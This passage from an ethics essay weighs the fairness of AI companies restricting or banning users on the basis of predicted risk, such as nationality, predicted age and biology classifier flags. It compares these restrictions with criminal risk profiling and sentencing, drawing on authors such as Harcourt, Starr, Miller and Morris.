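A user flagged for her own requests has a weaker complaint than the woman in the example, because the company is looking at something she chose to do, though it may be only a small part of what she did. If the rest of the conversation shows that the virologist is writing an exam for her students, a reviewer could find that out in five minutes. Banning her permanently without that review would fail both tests. Even a five-minute review may be too much to require before a milder restriction, such as a week of slower answers.

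Nationality is a clearer case, at least if it was the reason for the bans after users submitted Russian passports. The paying subscriber in New Zealand had presumably used Claude before the identity check, so Anthropic had some evidence of what she did with it. Ignoring that evidence in favor of her passport would fail both tests too. Someone opening a first account is a harder case because the company knows much less about her. Under Lippert-Rasmussen's test, it might be fair to rely on her nationality if that predicted misuse. Under Eidelson's, the company still could not assume that her nationality determines what she will do. If a law required the bans, though, Anthropic may not have been judging the banned users at all.

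Predicted age falls in between. OpenAI would ignore good evidence about how a particular teenager behaves if it applied its planned limits to every predicted minor. But almost everyone turns 18, while few people can change their nationality, and most people accept some limits on what minors can decide for themselves. An adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a teenager can also usually correct the mistake.

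Treating people as individuals can require a lot of information about them. A company that applied Lippert-Rasmussen's test strictly might read more private conversations and demand more documents. Some users would reasonably prefer a cruder judgment, so what counts as "reasonable" to collect has to depend partly on what people want to keep private.

### Effects on everyone else

Harcourt's objections in *Against Prediction* (2007) are mainly about what profiling does to society. One is that profiling can increase crime. If the police watch one group more closely, its members may offend less, but people in other groups may offend more because the police are watching them less. Whether total crime rises depends on how strongly each group responds.

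Suppose an AI company moves some of its reviewers to accounts in a region that its profile marks as high-risk. The region has 1,000 misusers, and fewer reviewers are left to watch the 10,000 misusers elsewhere. If the number of misusers falls by 10 percent in the region and rises by 2 percent elsewhere, there are 100 fewer in the region and 200 more elsewhere, so the total rises by 100 even if the profile was accurate.

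This objection probably matters less for AI than for policing, since a classifier can check every account. It still applies to human reviewers, who can't, but only if misusers notice which accounts the reviewers check.

Harcourt also argues that profiling deepens disparities. Suppose two regions have 100 misusers each, and the company spends 80 percent of its review time on the first. It finds 40 misusers there and 10 in the other. If it divides next year's time in proportion to those results, it will again spend 80 percent on the first region, which will still appear to have more misusers. The company could discover the error by reviewing a random sample from both regions.

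The legal scholar Sonja Starr objected in a 2014 article to risk scores that count poverty and demographic traits against defendants. Miller and Morris would allow some of what worries her. In their example, two men have committed the same crime and have the same record, but one dropped out of school, while the other has a job to return to and a supportive family. They would let a judge send only the first to prison. Starr argues that such differences in sentencing amount to punishing people for being poor. She also points out that a score predicts whether someone will reoffend, but not how much a longer sentence would change that likelihood.

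Miller and Morris reply that judges' hidden hunches are more likely than an explicit score to discriminate against Black defendants. Slobogin (2024) also defends risk tools against charges of injustice, and expects that risk-based sentencing, if done properly, would significantly reduce prison populations. These are good replies if the alternative is a biased judge or a longer sentence for everyone. They are weaker as a defense of restricting AI users, because a company can often check the request instead of restricting the account.

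Poverty can also make it harder for a user to escape a wrong flag, because the verification programs for security workers require a paid plan. A student who can't afford one is no more dangerous than a professional who can, but has fewer ways to show that.

A company can also use a useful score for the wrong purpose. Collins (2018), in *Punishing Risk*, objects that courts decide sentences using risk tools that developers didn't design for sentencing. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it built a classifier to send doubtful requests for a second look and then banned accounts based on its flags.

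### How far the comparison with prison holds

The table compares the two practices on the points that matter most for fairness.

| | Longer prison terms | Account restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| What the person loses | Years of liberty | Some or all of a service |
| Correcting a mistake | Release, but the years are gone | Restored access, but perhaps not lost work or income |
| Basis for acting | At least one conviction | Sometimes only flags |
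| Who decides | A judge, separate from the prosecutor | The company |
| Alternatives for the person | None | Other companies, if they offer what the person needs |
| Worst harm at stake | Usually one victim or a few | Possibly many deaths |

The smaller loss makes most of the objections less serious, including the complaint about false positives. But a ban harms some users far more than others. If a freelance programmer misses a deadline because of a ban and loses a client, restoring the account a month later won't bring the client back.

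A company has more freedom than a state to choose whom it deals with. A café doesn't need to hold a trial before turning away a customer who shouted at the staff last week. Users also agree to a company's terms when they sign up, while people are subject to criminal law whether or not they agree to it. But this argument depends on people having somewhere else to go. For centuries, English law required innkeepers to accept travelers who behaved themselves and could pay, partly because a traveler refused at night might have no other shelter.

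Ordinary work increasingly requires access to AI, and only a few companies offer the strongest models. A user banned by one of them can usually still find a decent model elsewhere. But if the other companies use similar classifiers, they may all wrongly flag the same biologist, who could then lose access everywhere without any company intending it. The possibility of using another company's model is then a weak reason to refuse her a hearing.

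A state can claim to punish on behalf of the public, under laws that the public can change. OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies without that authority, so they have a better claim to protect people from their products than to give users what they deserve. A proportionate precaution is therefore easier to defend than a ban meant as punishment.

AI companies also help create the risk. Floud and Young's argument leaves the risk with either the offender or his potential victims, because the state doesn't create the danger. Miller and Morris mention pesticides, where consumers, farmers, taxpayers or industry could bear the burden of a hazard. An AI company earns money from a model that someone might misuse, so it seems fair for the company to bear some of the cost of telling dangerous users from harmless ones. It could pay for more reviewers or compensate people it wrongly bans.

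The scale of the possible harm is the best reason to allow some predictive restrictions. A robber usually threatens a few people at a time, but someone with effective help in making a biological weapon might kill thousands. As with the metal detector, even a very small chance of such a disaster can justify a small burden, and the rule given earlier can justify a larger one. It matters that the burden is small for each person who bears it, not just on average.

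It also matters how often the burden falls on the same person. Everyone in Reagan's audience walked through the detector once. A biology classifier barely affects most users, but it can send the same virologist to a weaker model every working day. She bears that burden for everyone else's safety, so she has a reasonable claim to a quick way to get an exemption, even if the classifier is worth having.
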